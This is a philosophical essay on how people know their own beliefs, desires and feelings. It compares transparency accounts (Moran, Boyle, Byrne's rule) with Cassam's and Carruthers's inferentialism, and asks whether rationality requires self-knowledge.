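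The reply about alienation concedes that people have beliefs, fears and desires that they can't discover by considering their reasons, and that they need some other way of knowing about these. It is also hard to see how someone using the method could tell when it had failed. The man in the corridor can notice his racing heart, but Karen has no similar sign that she is wrong to conclude she has stopped thinking herself hopeless. That false conclusion may seem just as obvious to her as a true one.

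Calling these failures alienation also suggests that something has gone wrong and needs explaining. This fits the analyst's patient, but it fits Karen less well. Her belief probably survived because she had stopped keeping track of its basis. People hold most of their beliefs this way, since few of us could say where we learned that Lima is in Peru. The spider case doesn't fit well either, because the man feels afraid and knows it immediately, without having to work it out from his behaviour as an observer would.

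Boyle allows for such knowledge in *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (Boyle 2011) by distinguishing knowledge of oneself as an agent from knowledge of oneself as a "patient", someone to whom things happen. The man's knowledge of his fear could be of the second kind, while Moran describes knowledge of attitudes that people form by making up their minds. The division is reasonable, but it makes rationalism a theory of only some self-knowledge. How much it covers depends on how many of our attitudes we keep in line with our judgements, and nobody has measured that.

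### Harder questions, and judgements already made

Cassam also objects that the method often replaces an easy question with a hard one. A woman at a bar can usually tell at once whether she wants a vodka martini, but it is much harder to say whether she rationally *ought* to want one, because that might depend on her liver, her plans for tomorrow and perhaps the purpose of human life. Carruthers agrees that people often know what they want or believe without being able to work out what they should. In those cases, they can't have learned what they want or believe by first working out what they should.

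This is more convincing for desires than for beliefs. "Is it raining?" is no harder to answer than "Do I believe that it's raining?" But even with beliefs, people often know the answer without considering any reasons. In his half of the exchange *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle 2011), Alex Byrne gives the example of knowing that he believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. He simply recalls where Obama was born, without weighing the evidence. Byrne thinks Moran has relied too heavily on cases where people are still making up their minds. Nishi Shah and David Velleman make a related point: someone who wants to know whether she *now* believes something should not start a new investigation into whether it is true.

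Boyle argues that Moran's kind of self-knowledge is nevertheless fundamental. As Byrne reconstructs the argument, anyone who speaks with understanding can make a claim when she thinks there are good enough grounds for it. If she makes it sincerely, she takes it to be true, and to take something to be true is to believe it. She is therefore entitled to add "I believe" to what she says, and anyone capable of self-knowledge must be able to know her beliefs in this way. Byrne replies that the argument works just as well for people who made up their minds years ago, so it doesn't show that deliberation is fundamental. He also denies that the argument establishes an entitlement, because it shows only that the added "I believe" would be true, and a speaker can say something true without knowing that it is.

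Carruthers objects more generally that the method depends on already having some other kind of self-knowledge. Suppose a woman decides that she ought to believe there will be a war, and concludes that she does believe it. He says she must first have known what she had decided. But her decision is itself a mental event, an occurrent judgement, and the method can explain how she knows about it only by adding a further judgement, which she would also have to know about.

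Boyle answers with a theory of reflection, which holds that people are implicitly aware of their beliefs in the very act of judging. He draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a man absorbed in counting his cigarettes. The man isn't thinking about himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he says "I'm counting" without having to find out. On Boyle's view, when the woman judges that there will be a war, she is similarly already aware of believing it. To say "I believe there will be a war", she only has to reflect on this awareness and make it explicit. She doesn't first need separate knowledge of her judgement.

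It is hard to say what implicit awareness is. Boyle says that someone can have it without having the concept of belief. But Roessler points out that she can't know *that she believes* something without that concept, so her implicit awareness doesn't yet seem to be knowledge of a fact about herself. If it isn't, it looks like a basis on which she later acquires such knowledge, and Boyle was trying to avoid giving self-knowledge a basis of this sort. Roessler suggests, more modestly, that the man counting cigarettes already has the concepts he needs and knows what he is doing, and that his implicit awareness of it is just his ability to say so straight away. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain much about how he is able to do that.

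### Byrne's rule

Byrne agrees with Evans that people look outward to learn what they believe, but he doesn't think they have to consider what they ought to believe. He thinks that they follow a simple rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

Here p stands for any claim, such as "there will be a war". Byrne compares the rule to an ordinary one: if the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door. A woman follows the doorbell rule when she recognises that the bell is ringing and for that reason believes that someone is there. She follows Byrne's rule when she recognises that there will be a war and for that reason believes that she believes there will be a war.

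This looks like terrible reasoning. A ringing bell is good evidence of a visitor, but a coming war is very poor evidence that a particular woman believes one is coming, since many things are true that she has never thought of. Boyle calls the inference "mad", and a review of Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that this may be the most pressing worry about Byrne's view.

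Byrne defends the rule by arguing that it can hardly lead to a false conclusion. A person who reasons from the premise that there will be a war has to accept that premise, and accepting it means believing it. So when she concludes that she believes there will be a war, she is right. She only *follows* the rule if she knows that the premise is true, but her conclusion about herself is true even if she is mistaken about the war and merely tries to follow the rule. Byrne therefore calls the rule "strongly self-verifying". The only exception he allows is that she might lose the belief just before she reaches the conclusion.

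The rule thus works for foolish beliefs as well as sensible ones. Byrne borrows the example of a man who believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so. No stranger is coming, and he has no good reason to expect one. But when he reasons "I will meet a beautiful stranger, so I believe that I will", his conclusion about what he believes is true. The thief's mother can reason in the same way from the premise that her son is innocent. Neither of them needs to start from a rational belief, or even to have a view about what it would be rational to believe.

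A true conclusion may not be knowledge, especially if it comes from a false premise. Suppose a man wrongly thinks his colleague Jones owns a Ford and infers that somebody in the office owns one. If another colleague happens to own a Ford, he is right only by luck. Byrne thinks this inference fails to give knowledge because its conclusion could easily have been false, unlike that of the man who believes the fortune-teller. Byrne admits that this doesn't prove that the rule gives people knowledge. But he argues that people seem to form beliefs about their own beliefs by following it, so we should assume they gain knowledge that way unless someone shows otherwise.

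The theory also explains why self-knowledge is special without supposing that people have a special faculty for it. The rule is reliable for oneself but unreliable for other people, since "it will rain, so André believes that it will rain" is often wrong. Following the rule requires only the abilities someone already uses to infer from a ringing doorbell that there is a person at the door.

### From belief to desire

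Byrne extends the approach to desire with a similar rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. In his example, he is choosing between staying at home to crochet and going to a John Tesh concert. He compares the two evenings, finds that the concert is desirable, and concludes that he wants to go. The rule has an exception for cases where he already intends to do something else that is incompatible with going to the concert, and he finds that other plan neither desirable nor better overall.

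Roche explains that Byrne calls an option "desirable" if it has the qualities that cause people to desire things. The drinker can admit that the martini is desirable in this sense, since it is cold, strong and within reach. He can then correctly conclude that he wants it, even though he doesn't think it is worth wanting. If "desirable" meant "worth wanting", the rule would fail for him just as Moran's method did.

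Conlan, Merlo and Wright note that Byrne himself calls this sense of "desirable" easy to miss. They ask why anyone would answer "Do I want a martini?", which is hard to misunderstand, by first answering a question that is easy to misunderstand. Cassam similarly objects to replacing easy questions with hard ones. There is also a problem with either reading of "desirable". If it means having qualities that make people in general want a drink, a man who hates gin will wrongly conclude that he wants a martini. If it means having qualities that make *him* want one, he seems to need some knowledge of his own desires before he can apply the rule.

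Byrne might handle the spider case better by following his rule for disgust, which tells a person to believe that he feels disgust at something if the thing is disgusting and produces disgust reactions in him. With a similar rule for fear, the man in the corridor could learn that he is afraid by noticing how the spider looks and that his heart is racing. He wouldn't need to think his fear reasonable. But he would be relying on evidence about himself as well as the spider, and a friend beside him could use much of the same evidence.

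### Wright's criticism

Conlan, Merlo and Wright think that Byrne's account fails even for belief. They argue that a person who reaches a true conclusion by inference doesn't know it if her reasoning was irrational, and that "p, so I believe that p" is irrational because the premise gives the conclusion almost no support. Byrne could say that this is a step people's minds reliably take, not an inference. The critics reply that he would then need a special mechanism to produce the step, which is what he wanted to avoid. They also consider whether people could follow it as a rule without inferring anything. They doubt this, since people can't ordinarily form a belief at will, and the premise gives them no reason to form this one.

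The critics also deny that people follow Byrne's rule. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't. Whichever is true, the rule tells us to believe that we believe it, but nobody thinks they have broken a rule by having no opinion. Byrne could reply that the rule applies only when a person has *concluded* that p. The critics argue that she would then have to know what she has concluded, so following the rule would require some of the self-knowledge it was supposed to explain. This argument is close to Carruthers's objection.

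The argument from Proxima Centauri seems to prove too much. Under the doorbell rule, people should believe that someone is at the door if the bell rings, but nobody feels at fault for missing a bell that rang while she was out. She follows the rule when she hears the bell, without first having to know that she has heard it. Being in the right state can be enough to prompt her next thought. Byrne can say the same of a person who believes there will be a war. If so, he can answer both this criticism and Carruthers's, though he still has to explain why a conclusion drawn from such a poor premise should count as knowledge.

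A more serious problem, which Conlan, Merlo and Wright point out, is that a judgement may not "stick" as a standing belief. Suppose Ralph sincerely judges that men and women are equally intelligent, but the way he treats his students suggests that he at best half believes it. If he follows Byrne's rule, he will still conclude that he believes it. The rule guarantees a true conclusion only if judging that something is so is enough for believing it.

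### Whether Cassam's objections miss Byrne

Roche complains that Cassam gives Byrne too little attention, and that neither of Cassam's main objections to rationalism straightforwardly applies to Byrne's view. Roche is largely right about belief. Byrne's rule doesn't mention what anyone ought to believe, so it isn't affected by the fact that people often believe what they shouldn't. When a person already has an opinion, the rule doesn't replace an easy question with a hard one, because she only has to recall her opinion. Cassam's version of the method fails for Karen, but she can use Byrne's rule successfully if it still seems to her that she is hopeless at history.

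But suppose that Karen sincerely judges that she is *not* hopeless at history and still dreads it. If she follows Byrne's rule, she will conclude that she thinks she is capable, which leaves out something important about her state of mind. Her attitudes conflict with her judgement about her ability at history rather than with her judgement about what she ought to believe. Cassam could restate his objection in terms of this conflict, and it would then apply to Byrne, but only in cases like Ralph's and this second Karen's. These are probably a small part of the mismatch Cassam describes.

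Roche says that people's desires may match their judgements of desirability even if they don't match what it would be rational to want. How likely this is depends on what "desirable" means. The more closely Byrne ties the word to what a particular person is drawn to, the better the match will be, and the less the person learns about their desires by looking at the world.

Byrne's disagreement with Cassam is narrower than Moran's. According to Andreotta and Winokur, Cassam argues in a newer essay on Evans that the transparency method is only one possible route to self-knowledge, and that the knowledge it yields isn't immediate. Moran and Boyle would resist the second claim, but Byrne already treats the method as a kind of inference. He and Cassam mainly disagree about where the inference starts. Byrne thinks a woman can infer "I believe there will be a war" from "there will be a war" with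 no evidence about herself, while Cassam thinks she normally needs some.

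## Learning one's own mind by inference from evidence

The idea that people need evidence to know their own minds is older than Cassam's book. Gilbert Ryle seemed to hold it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, many readers thought had put an end to Cartesian dualism. Ryle wrote that he could find out the same sorts of things about himself as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same". A woman learns that her sister is jealous by noticing what her sister says and does. If Ryle meant what he seems to say, she learns of her own jealousy in the same way.

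Philosophers often quote this remark to argue that inferentialism is absurd. Byrne defends Ryle by denying that he really thought it. Donald Davidson said Ryle was simply wrong, since people seldom need evidence to find out what they believe and normally know it before they speak or act. In a draft of his chapter *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, Cassam replies that some psychologists have found experimental support for a view like Ryle's.

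He mainly has in mind the social psychologist Daryl Bem, who named Ryle as a forerunner. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people learn their own attitudes and emotions partly by inferring them from their behaviour and the circumstances in which they act. When a person's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, Bem says, she is in the same position as someone watching her.

Bem applied the theory to an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Sixty students did long, repetitive tasks. Some were then paid $1 and others $20 to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable, while a control group only did the tasks. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those paid $20, whose ratings were close to the control group's. Bem argued that a student paid $20 can attribute his praise to the money, while a student paid $1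 can't, and so infers that he must have enjoyed the tasks.

Cassam takes this as a case of people coming to know their attitudes from their behaviour, but it may be a better example of people getting them wrong. The experimenters assigned the students to groups at random, so those who received $1 probably found the tasks as dull as everyone else did. If they inferred that they had enjoyed themselves, they were probably mistaken. Festinger thought they changed their minds about the tasks because they were uncomfortable about having lied for so little. If so, their ratings may have been accurate, but they hadn't discovered an attitude they already had. Cassam acknowledges that Bem's theory is controversial among psychologists. At most, the experiment shows that people form some of their beliefs about themselves by inference from their behaviour.

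### Whether Katherine wants another child

The philosopher Krista Lawlor gave a more persuasive example in 2009, which relies more on feelings than on behaviour. Katherine has a son and can't tell whether she wants another child, so she starts paying attention to her thoughts and feelings. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" and feels a sense of ease. If the words hadn't felt right, she could have imagined having another child and noticed her reaction. Lawlor calls this "inference from internal promptings".

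Katherine is looking for the best explanation of what she has noticed. Each piece of evidence is weak by itself. She may linger over the memory because she misses her son's babyhood, and she may envy the fuss over her acquaintance. But a desire for another child would explain both reactions, and also why it feels right to say that she wants one. Unless she can think of something else that explains all three equally well, she has good reason to conclude that she wants another child.

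Katherine could go wrong in several places. She might mistake irritation with someone she has never liked for envy, and Cassam agrees that if she isn't justified in thinking it is envy, she can't use it to support her conclusion. She could also be right about what she feels but wrong about why. In his review of Cassam, Carruthers points out that moods, surroundings and the weather influence the feelings people rely on when making decisions, and that it isn't obvious how anyone could separate these influences from their feelings about the thing itself. Her sense of ease might also be relief at having settled the question, in which case concluding "I don't want another child" might have felt just as good.

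Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Cassam on inferentialism*, suggest that Katherine's evidence may instead bear on whether she *should* want another child, in which case she would be making up her mind, much as Moran describes. This fits her memory of the newborn quite well, since the memory reminds her of something good about having a baby. It fits her envy less well, because envying someone is a poor reason to have a child, though Katherine might take the envy as a sign that a child would make her happy.

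Some experiments support using imagination in this way. Gertler cites studies by Oliver Schultheiss and Joachim Brunstein, which suggest that people can detect motives they aren't conscious of by vividly imagining a future situation and noticing how it would make them feel. Participants in those studies imagined playing a competitive video game, though, and Gertler notes that people probably have less invested in that than in the question of having a child.

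### Cassam's version

Lawlor was giving a counterexample to rationalists who think that anyone who learns of an attitude by inference must be alienated from it. As Gertler points out, she didn't claim that people normally know their attitudes by inference. She also conceded that people may be unable to have very simple desires without knowing about them. Cassam makes the stronger claim that inference from evidence is the normal way to know any standing attitude.

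He allows many kinds of evidence, including behaviour, inner speech, dreams, mental images and passing feelings. Someone may order champagne and immediately realise that they wanted a martini all along, or say that the government will win the next election and notice that it doesn't sound true to them. To treat such reactions as evidence, a person has to assume something about how minds work, such as that people tend to envy those who have what they want. The person need never have put this assumption into words.

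Cassam argues that inferring their own states doesn't make people as unrealistically intellectual as homo philosophicus, because the inferences are usually fast and automatic, and often unconscious. When a thirsty man "just knows" that he wants something cool to drink, he may have inferred it without noticing. Cassam likes this suggestion because it explains how people know all their desires in the same way, with some easier to infer than others. He also thinks that many supposed examples of immediate self-knowledge aren't self-knowledge. For example, if the man tells a waiter that he'd like something cool to drink, he is placing an order rather than describing his mind.

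This view implies that ignorance of one's desires is the default, but such ignorance needn't be common. Nearly everyone who wants a drink, for example, has plenty of evidence that they want one.

Cassam also replies to the charge of alienation, that people can't identify with desires they know about by inference. If Katherine's desire recurs in her dreams and daydreams, he says, learning of it from them may make it feel more fully her own. He also imagines a woman who has never wanted children but comes to want one after persuading herself that she ought to. That desire fits her reasons but may feel foreign to her. This is a good reply to the charge of alienation, but it doesn't answer Boyle's complaint that someone who has to find out what she believes sounds like her own biographer. The complaint has less force for desires, because Katherine could decide that a second child would be a good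 idea and still wonder whether she wants one.

### One faculty, turned on oneself

In a draft of his next chapter, *Knowing Your Evidence*, Cassam draws on Carruthers's interpretive sensory access theory. Carruthers holds that people know their own thoughts through the same faculty that tells them what others think, based on what they see and hear. On his view, this faculty has no direct access to their judgements and decisions, and instead interprets what they perceive of their own behaviour and circumstances, along with their inner speech, images and feelings.

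Suppose a man in a meeting hears "this is pointless" in his inner speech, feels restless and notices that he keeps looking at the clock. His mind-reading faculty interprets these cues, and he becomes aware of having judged that the meeting is a waste of time. The words in his head were not the judgement. Carruthers says that all speech needs interpreting, including one's own. Cassam illustrates this with Katherine, who says "I want another one" to herself while folding her son's clothes. She knows at once that she means another child, but only because she knows what she is doing and what she has been thinking about.

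Carruthers expects people to confabulate often, because one process produces both their true and their false beliefs about their thoughts. When the cues are misleading, a person should sincerely report a judgement she never made, and it should seem as obvious to her as a real one. Her mistakes should also resemble those an observer would make from the same cues. In some experiments, people sincerely give false reasons for their choices, but someone can be wrong about why she chose the blue coat and still know that she chose it. A defender of inner sense can also say that people observe their thoughts directly when they can and guess only when they can't. To rule this out, Carruthers needs cases in which people confabulate about a present thought that an inner sense should have detected.

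The theory may also imply that nobody has conscious beliefs. Many philosophers hold that a belief is conscious only if its owner can know about it without relying on evidence. Carruthers argues in his review that if they are right, and people can know their beliefs only through evidence, then no belief is conscious. People would still be conscious of inner speech, images and feelings.

This is less startling if we reject the first premise. We might call a belief conscious when a person can state it and reason from it, regardless of how they know they have it. The other premise is also open to question. In passages that Cassam quotes, Carruthers said in 2009 that people *always* learn of their judgements and decisions by interpreting themselves, but in 2011 he said that access to attitudes is "almost always interpretive". The weaker claim supports only the conclusion that conscious beliefs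 are rare.

### A thought that has had no effects yet

Boghossian's best-known objection to Ryle, in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, uses the example of a woman who thinks, "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias", and immediately knows that she has thought it. She can't have inferred this from her behaviour, because the thought hasn't had time to affect her behaviour. Boghossian expects that, whatever other evidence an inferentialist says she needs, we could describe someone who knows her own thought without that evidence.

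Cassam (2015), in *What Asymmetry?*, replies that the example concerns an occurrent thought, so it doesn't show how anyone knows a standing belief or desire. He also says that Boghossian considers only behavioural evidence, and that the woman might have made an inference without noticing it. Besides, what justifies her belief is a separate question from how she arrived at it, and can't be answered by asking how things seem to her.

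The point about occurrent thoughts is a good defence of Ryle's view about standing attitudes, but Cassam can't rely on it entirely, because he also says that people often know their passing feelings and inner speech by inference. Carruthers can't rely on it at all, since his theory is mainly about current thoughts. He can say that the woman hears the sentence about composers in her inner speech, so she has evidence as soon as she has the thought. This may be enough for Boghossian's example, in which she only entertains the idea. But if entertaining the idea just *is* saying the sentence to herself and understanding it, she seems to have nothing left to infer.

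### The regress

Boghossian also argues that people couldn't know all their own mental states by inference if internalism about justification is true. Internalists hold that a belief isn't justified if it looks irrational from the believer's own standpoint. Boghossian's example is Sam, who believes without any good reason that he is clairvoyant. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, although news reports and apparently live television pictures place the President in Washington. The reports are part of an official hoax, the President really is in New York, and Sam really is clairvoyant, but his belief still seems unjustified. Internalists conclude that someone who relies on evidence must grasp how it supports her belief.

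Suppose Anna infers that she believes her brother is honest from the fact that she once lent him money without asking for a receipt. According to Boghossian, her belief about herself is justified only if it meets six conditions:

1. Anna believes that she believes her brother is honest.
2. She believes that she lent him money without a receipt.
3. The fact that she did so justifies the claim that she believes he is honest.
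4. She knows that she has the belief about the loan.
5. She knows that having this belief justifies her in thinking that she believes he is honest.
6. She thinks that she believes he is honest *because* of what she knows under conditions 4 and 5.

The trouble comes from condition 4, which already requires Anna to know one of her own beliefs. If people know their beliefs only by inference, she must have inferred that she has the belief about the loan from another belief, which she must also know she has, and so on without end. Boghossian sets aside the more familiar regress, in which every belief needs another belief to justify it, by not requiring Anna's belief about the loan to be justified. The regress about self-knowledge still arises because she has to know that she has the belief.

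Cassam replies that people can infer their attitudes from things that aren't beliefs. Katherine, for example, starts from a pang of envy and a memory. If she can know about these without inference, the regress stops. This seems right, and it is consistent with Boghossian's argument, since he concludes only that people must be able to know *some* of their mental states without inference.

Another way to avoid the problem is to reject internalism. Byrne and Paul note that, according to critics, Boghossian's version requires too much intellectual sophistication. A seven-year-old can know that she believes her dog is in the garden without having any views about what justifies what. But an inferentialist who says that Anna needn't be aware of her evidence has to explain why she isn't like Sam, who is right without having any idea why.

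### How the evidence is known

Cassam doesn't drop condition 4 entirely. He compares two ways of learning that there is a pig nearby. Someone who sees the pig relies on her visual experience but needn't know anything about it. Someone who infers it from droppings and half-eaten pig food has to know that the droppings are there. Katherine is also inferring from evidence, so she has to know about her promptings, at least if she infers consciously.

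Cassam thinks Katherine infers her feelings as well as her desire, though it would be simpler to say that she knows her feelings just by having them and infers only the desire. He doubts that a yearning for another child has a distinctive feel. People yearn for all sorts of things, and it would be strange if each yearning felt different. Katherine identifies hers partly by remembering that she has been wondering for weeks whether to have another child. Cassam counts her belief about the yearning as inferred because that memory helps to justify it.

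Lynch is unconvinced by Cassam's argument in his *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* (2016). He points out that if Katherine suddenly yearns for tea while thinking about children, she won't mistake this for a yearning for a child. If her husband has been pressing her to have another baby, the recent context fits a yearning for a baby and a yearning for him to stop equally well, yet she may easily know which one she has. Byrne and Paul add that Katherine must know she has a prompting before she can interpret it, and Cassam's argument doesn't explain how she knows that. Pedrini, in *The "crux" of internal promptings*, also denies that inferentialism can account for knowledge of promptings, and reports that Coliva agrees for different reasons.

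Cassam grants that people may know simple sensations such as pain without inference, but he thinks this contributes little to their knowledge of their attitudes. He suggests that people otherwise interpret their attitudes and feelings in light of each other. He compares this to solving simultaneous equations, and says the circularity is harmless if the circle is wide enough and nobody has to know something already in order to learn it.

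The comparison weakens Cassam's case, though. We can solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 only because we already have the 10 and the 2. Katherine likewise needs to start from something she hasn't worked out from the rest. It could be modest, such as knowing that she feels a pang or that certain words have just gone through her head. Cassam's argument makes it plausible that she often has to infer what the pang is about, but not that she has to infer that she feels it.

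### Whether "inference" still says anything

Knowledge can be inferential in two senses. It is inferential in the psychological sense if a person reached it from other information, perhaps unconsciously. It is inferential in the epistemic sense if her justification comes partly from her justification for believing something else, however she reached it. Cassam claims that self-knowledge is normally inferential in the epistemic sense and often in the psychological sense too.

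This makes the doctrine very broad, and Cassam counts even Moran's method as a kind of inference. Anyone who uses the method assumes that their reflection settles what they believe. Cassam argues that this assumption helps justify their conclusion about themselves, and so makes their knowledge inferential in the epistemic sense. Moran could reply that the assumption has to be true for the method to work, but that the person needn't rely on it as a reason. Cassam says that Moran hasn't shown this, but Cassam hasn't shown that the person must rely on it.

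Lynch objects that unconscious inference looks ad hoc if the only reason to believe in it is that the theory requires it. He asks what premise could lead a man to infer that he believes he is wearing socks. Cassam suggests the premise that the man *judges* that he is wearing them. But if judging something includes believing it, the man can't know that he has made the judgement without already knowing that he has the belief. Saying "I'm wearing socks" to himself isn't enough for a judgement. In an example Cassam borrows from Schwitzgebel, a student repeats an obscure sentence of Kant's to himself with a feeling of assent but doesn't judge that it is true. Cassam could deny that judging includes believing, and Ralph's case gives him some reason to, but the man would still need a way of knowing that he has made the judgement.

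Inferentialism is informative when it predicts how people will go wrong. If Katherine infers what she wants from her feelings, a change in her feelings should change what she says she wants, even if her desire stays the same. If a gloomy week makes her say that she doesn't want a child after all, and she takes it back when the weather improves, that is some evidence that she was inferring, though not conclusive, because the weather might have changed the desire itself. Nobody has suggested what misleading evidence would look like for the belief about socks, so calling it inferential adds very little.

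Lynch also questions whether the evidence is always separate from what it is evidence of. If Romeo misses Juliet, wakes up thinking of her and resents her other admirers, he can conclude that he loves her, but these reactions are part of loving her. Lynch thinks inferentialists can accept this by saying that Romeo infers his love from some of its parts. He adds that this could explain why people know a simple sensation immediately, since they can be aware of all of it at once.

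### What is left of the difference between self and others

Winokur (2022) lists Carruthers and Cassam among those who deny that people's knowledge of their own attitudes is both more secure than their knowledge of other minds and different in kind. Cassam thinks philosophers have treated the difference as obvious when they should have argued for it. In his view, people infer both their own attitudes and other people's, but usually from different kinds of evidence. For example, Melissa has to judge her friend Katherine's attitudes by what Katherine says and does, while Katherine can also go by what she feels and imagines. If Katherine describes her feelings, Melissa can draw the same conclusion from them. Unlike Ryle, Cassam thinks people don't normally rely on behaviour to learn their own attitudes.

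It can also seem that people know other minds without inference. Marvin has sat through many conference talks beside his partner Maria, and when she looks incredulous he can see that she thinks the speaker is wrong. Cassam says that Marvin is still inferring, because he is justified only if he has reason to believe that the talk, and not indigestion, caused the look. Marvin isn't aware of inferring anything, but his feeling that he "just sees" what Maria thinks doesn't show that he hasn't. Cassam makes the same point about people's feeling that they just know what they themselves think.

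Rationalists have a further argument that the difference is one of kind. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire described a man who is unsure whether he wants to go to Italy, thinks it over and decides that he does. Since he made up his own mind, he seems not to need evidence of what he wants. Cassam compares him to a worker who makes models of Buckingham Palace. The worker may know without looking that a model has 27 windows, but only because he knows the design and that he usually follows it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the worker can miscount, and the model exists whether or not he is right about it. The mother who decides to take her son to lunch hasn't made anything separate from her decision that she could have got wrong. The comparison fits Katherine better, because making a decision can't settle whether she already wants a child.

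How much self-knowledge differs from knowledge of other people depends largely on how people know their promptings. If Katherine can know without inference that she feels a pang, while Melissa has to take her word for it or read it in her face, then their ways of knowing differ in kind, but only for passing states like the pang. *Knowledge, Belief, and the Asymmetry Thesis* takes a similar position about belief. It mostly agrees with the psychologists who doubt that there is any deep difference, but allows that some interesting ones remain. Once Katherine has told Melissa about the pang, Katherine may have no advantage in working out what it means, and Melissa may do it better if Katherine badly wants the answer to be no.

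## What self-knowledge is needed for

Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another child, but she may still reason well about schools, money and the weather. Tyler Burge and Sydney Shoemaker have argued that this kind of ignorance has limits, because people who didn't know their own beliefs could not be rational, or at least not in the way adult humans are. If they are right, widespread self-ignorance would mean that failures of rationality are widespread too.

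### Critical reasoning

In *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (Burge and Peacocke 1996), Burge started from critical reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, this is reasoning in which people are aware of their reasons as reasons. A woman reasons critically when she looks over her grounds for thinking her brother honest and asks whether they are good enough. It seems that she can't do this without knowing that she thinks he is honest. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, first sets out the argument roughly like this:

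1. Rational people have an obligation to satisfy certain norms, such as making their beliefs fit the evidence.
2. To satisfy some of these norms, they must reason critically about their attitudes.
3. They can't reason critically about their attitudes unless they can know what those attitudes are.
4. So they can meet their obligations only if they can know their attitudes.
5. If someone has an obligation to do something, she can do it.
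6. Therefore, rational people can know their attitudes.

Someone who thinks that people learn their attitudes by inference could accept all of this. Burge wants a stronger conclusion, that rational people can know their attitudes without relying on observation or inference. He imagines a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror realises that his evidence is very weak and that he ought to suspend judgement, but the belief persists, and he has to find a way to get rid of it. Burge says that in critical reasoning, seeing that a belief is unjustified removes it immediately, so the juror isn't reasoning critically. He thinks the juror knows his belief only as an observer would.

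Gertler replies that how a person knows about a belief is separate from whether the belief responds directly to her reasons. Suppose a second juror notices how much the defence lawyer irritates him, infers that he thinks the defendant is guilty, sees that the evidence is weak, and immediately drops the belief. He learned of his belief by inference, but he gave it up as quickly as Burge could require. The first juror's knowledge is useful too, because he can ask the judge to excuse him once he knows that his belief has outlasted his reasons for it.

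### The missing car

Shoemaker makes a similar claim about changing one's mind. He grants that people update most of their beliefs automatically. But when a person has to investigate, by running an experiment or collecting data, he says she does so deliberately and partly because of what she believes about her current beliefs. He concludes that "full human rationality" requires beliefs about one's own beliefs.

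In *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, Cassam tests both arguments on an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A woman sees no car in the driveway and infers that her husband isn't home yet. Then she remembers that the car has faulty brakes and may be at the garage. She realises the empty driveway is poor evidence that he is out, and drops the belief. She has thought about the car, the brakes and what the empty driveway is evidence for, but not about her beliefs. Peacocke calls this "second-tier" thinking. First-tier thinking is also about the world, but doesn't consider what is evidence for what.

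The woman is surely thinking rationally, and Gertler, reviewing Cassam's book, agrees with him that such reasoning needs no self-knowledge. Burge's second step therefore fails for the norm about evidence, because the woman satisfied that norm just by thinking about driveways and garages. If Burge replied that her reasoning isn't critical, since critical reasoning has to include thoughts about one's own thoughts, then she did what rationality required without reasoning critically. Shoemaker's argument fails at the premise that a deliberate investigation requires beliefs about one's beliefs.

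The woman can ring the garage simply because her husband may or may not be at home. A defender of Shoemaker might object that she wouldn't ring unless she realised that she didn't *know* where he was, which is a thought about herself. But a small child who can't find her ball behind the sofa will look under the table, and she needn't have any opinion about her own state of knowledge to do so.

Other cases do require self-knowledge. If a doctor tells a patient that last night's medicine makes people suspicious, the patient has to work out which of her opinions she formed last night. She can't learn that she began to distrust her neighbours at eleven o'clock just by thinking about the neighbours. So the argument supports the weaker conclusion that people need to know their beliefs in order to examine them *as* beliefs, for example by asking where they came from or what may have distorted them.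 Burge's wording is close to this, since Gertler quotes a sentence of his about how people ought to alter their attitudes "given that one had reflected on them". Cassam agrees that reflective reasoning is a considerable achievement and may be distinctively human, but adds that it isn't always worth doing, because it can slow people down and lead them to worse decisions.

### Whether a rational person could be self-blind

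Shoemaker's other argument is about an imaginary condition he calls self-blindness. A self-blind woman would be as intelligent and rational as anyone else, and would understand what beliefs are. But she could learn about her own beliefs only in ways open to other people, such as watching what she did or learning facts about her brain. Shoemaker thinks nobody could be like this. If people knew their beliefs through an inner sense, he argues, someone could lose that sense and remain rational, just as people can lose their sight. He concludes that there is no inner sense.

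He uses a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to argue that self-blindness is impossible. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" isn't a contradiction. It is often true of people who haven't looked out of the window, but it is absurd for anyone to assert it. A self-blind man might seem likely to say such things, since he could have good evidence of rain while his behaviour suggested that he didn't believe it was raining.

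*Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) sets out Shoemaker's answer, which concerns George, a supposedly self-blind man. Because George is rational and understands the word "believe", he sees that Moore's sentence is absurd and avoids it. He also sees that he should answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?" Parrott adds that George could say "I believe the keys are in my office" when he only has a hunch, as other people do. Nothing George says or does would then show that he is self-blind. Shoemaker asks how we could rule out that everybody is self-blind, and he takes this absurd result as a reason to reject the idea of self-blindness.

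Byrne and Paul aren't convinced that George could keep this up. Suppose his cat has come in soaking wet and rain was forecast, but he is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. He concludes from the cat and the forecast that it is raining, and from his own behaviour that he doesn't believe it. This would puzzle him, though it wouldn't puzzle anyone else. Shoemaker replies that George must also take into account that his evidence points to rain, which suggests that he does believe it and has perhaps mislaid his umbrella. But having this evidence means believing that the cat is wet and that rain was forecast. George can't take that into account unless he already knows some of his beliefs, and he is supposed to be self-blind.

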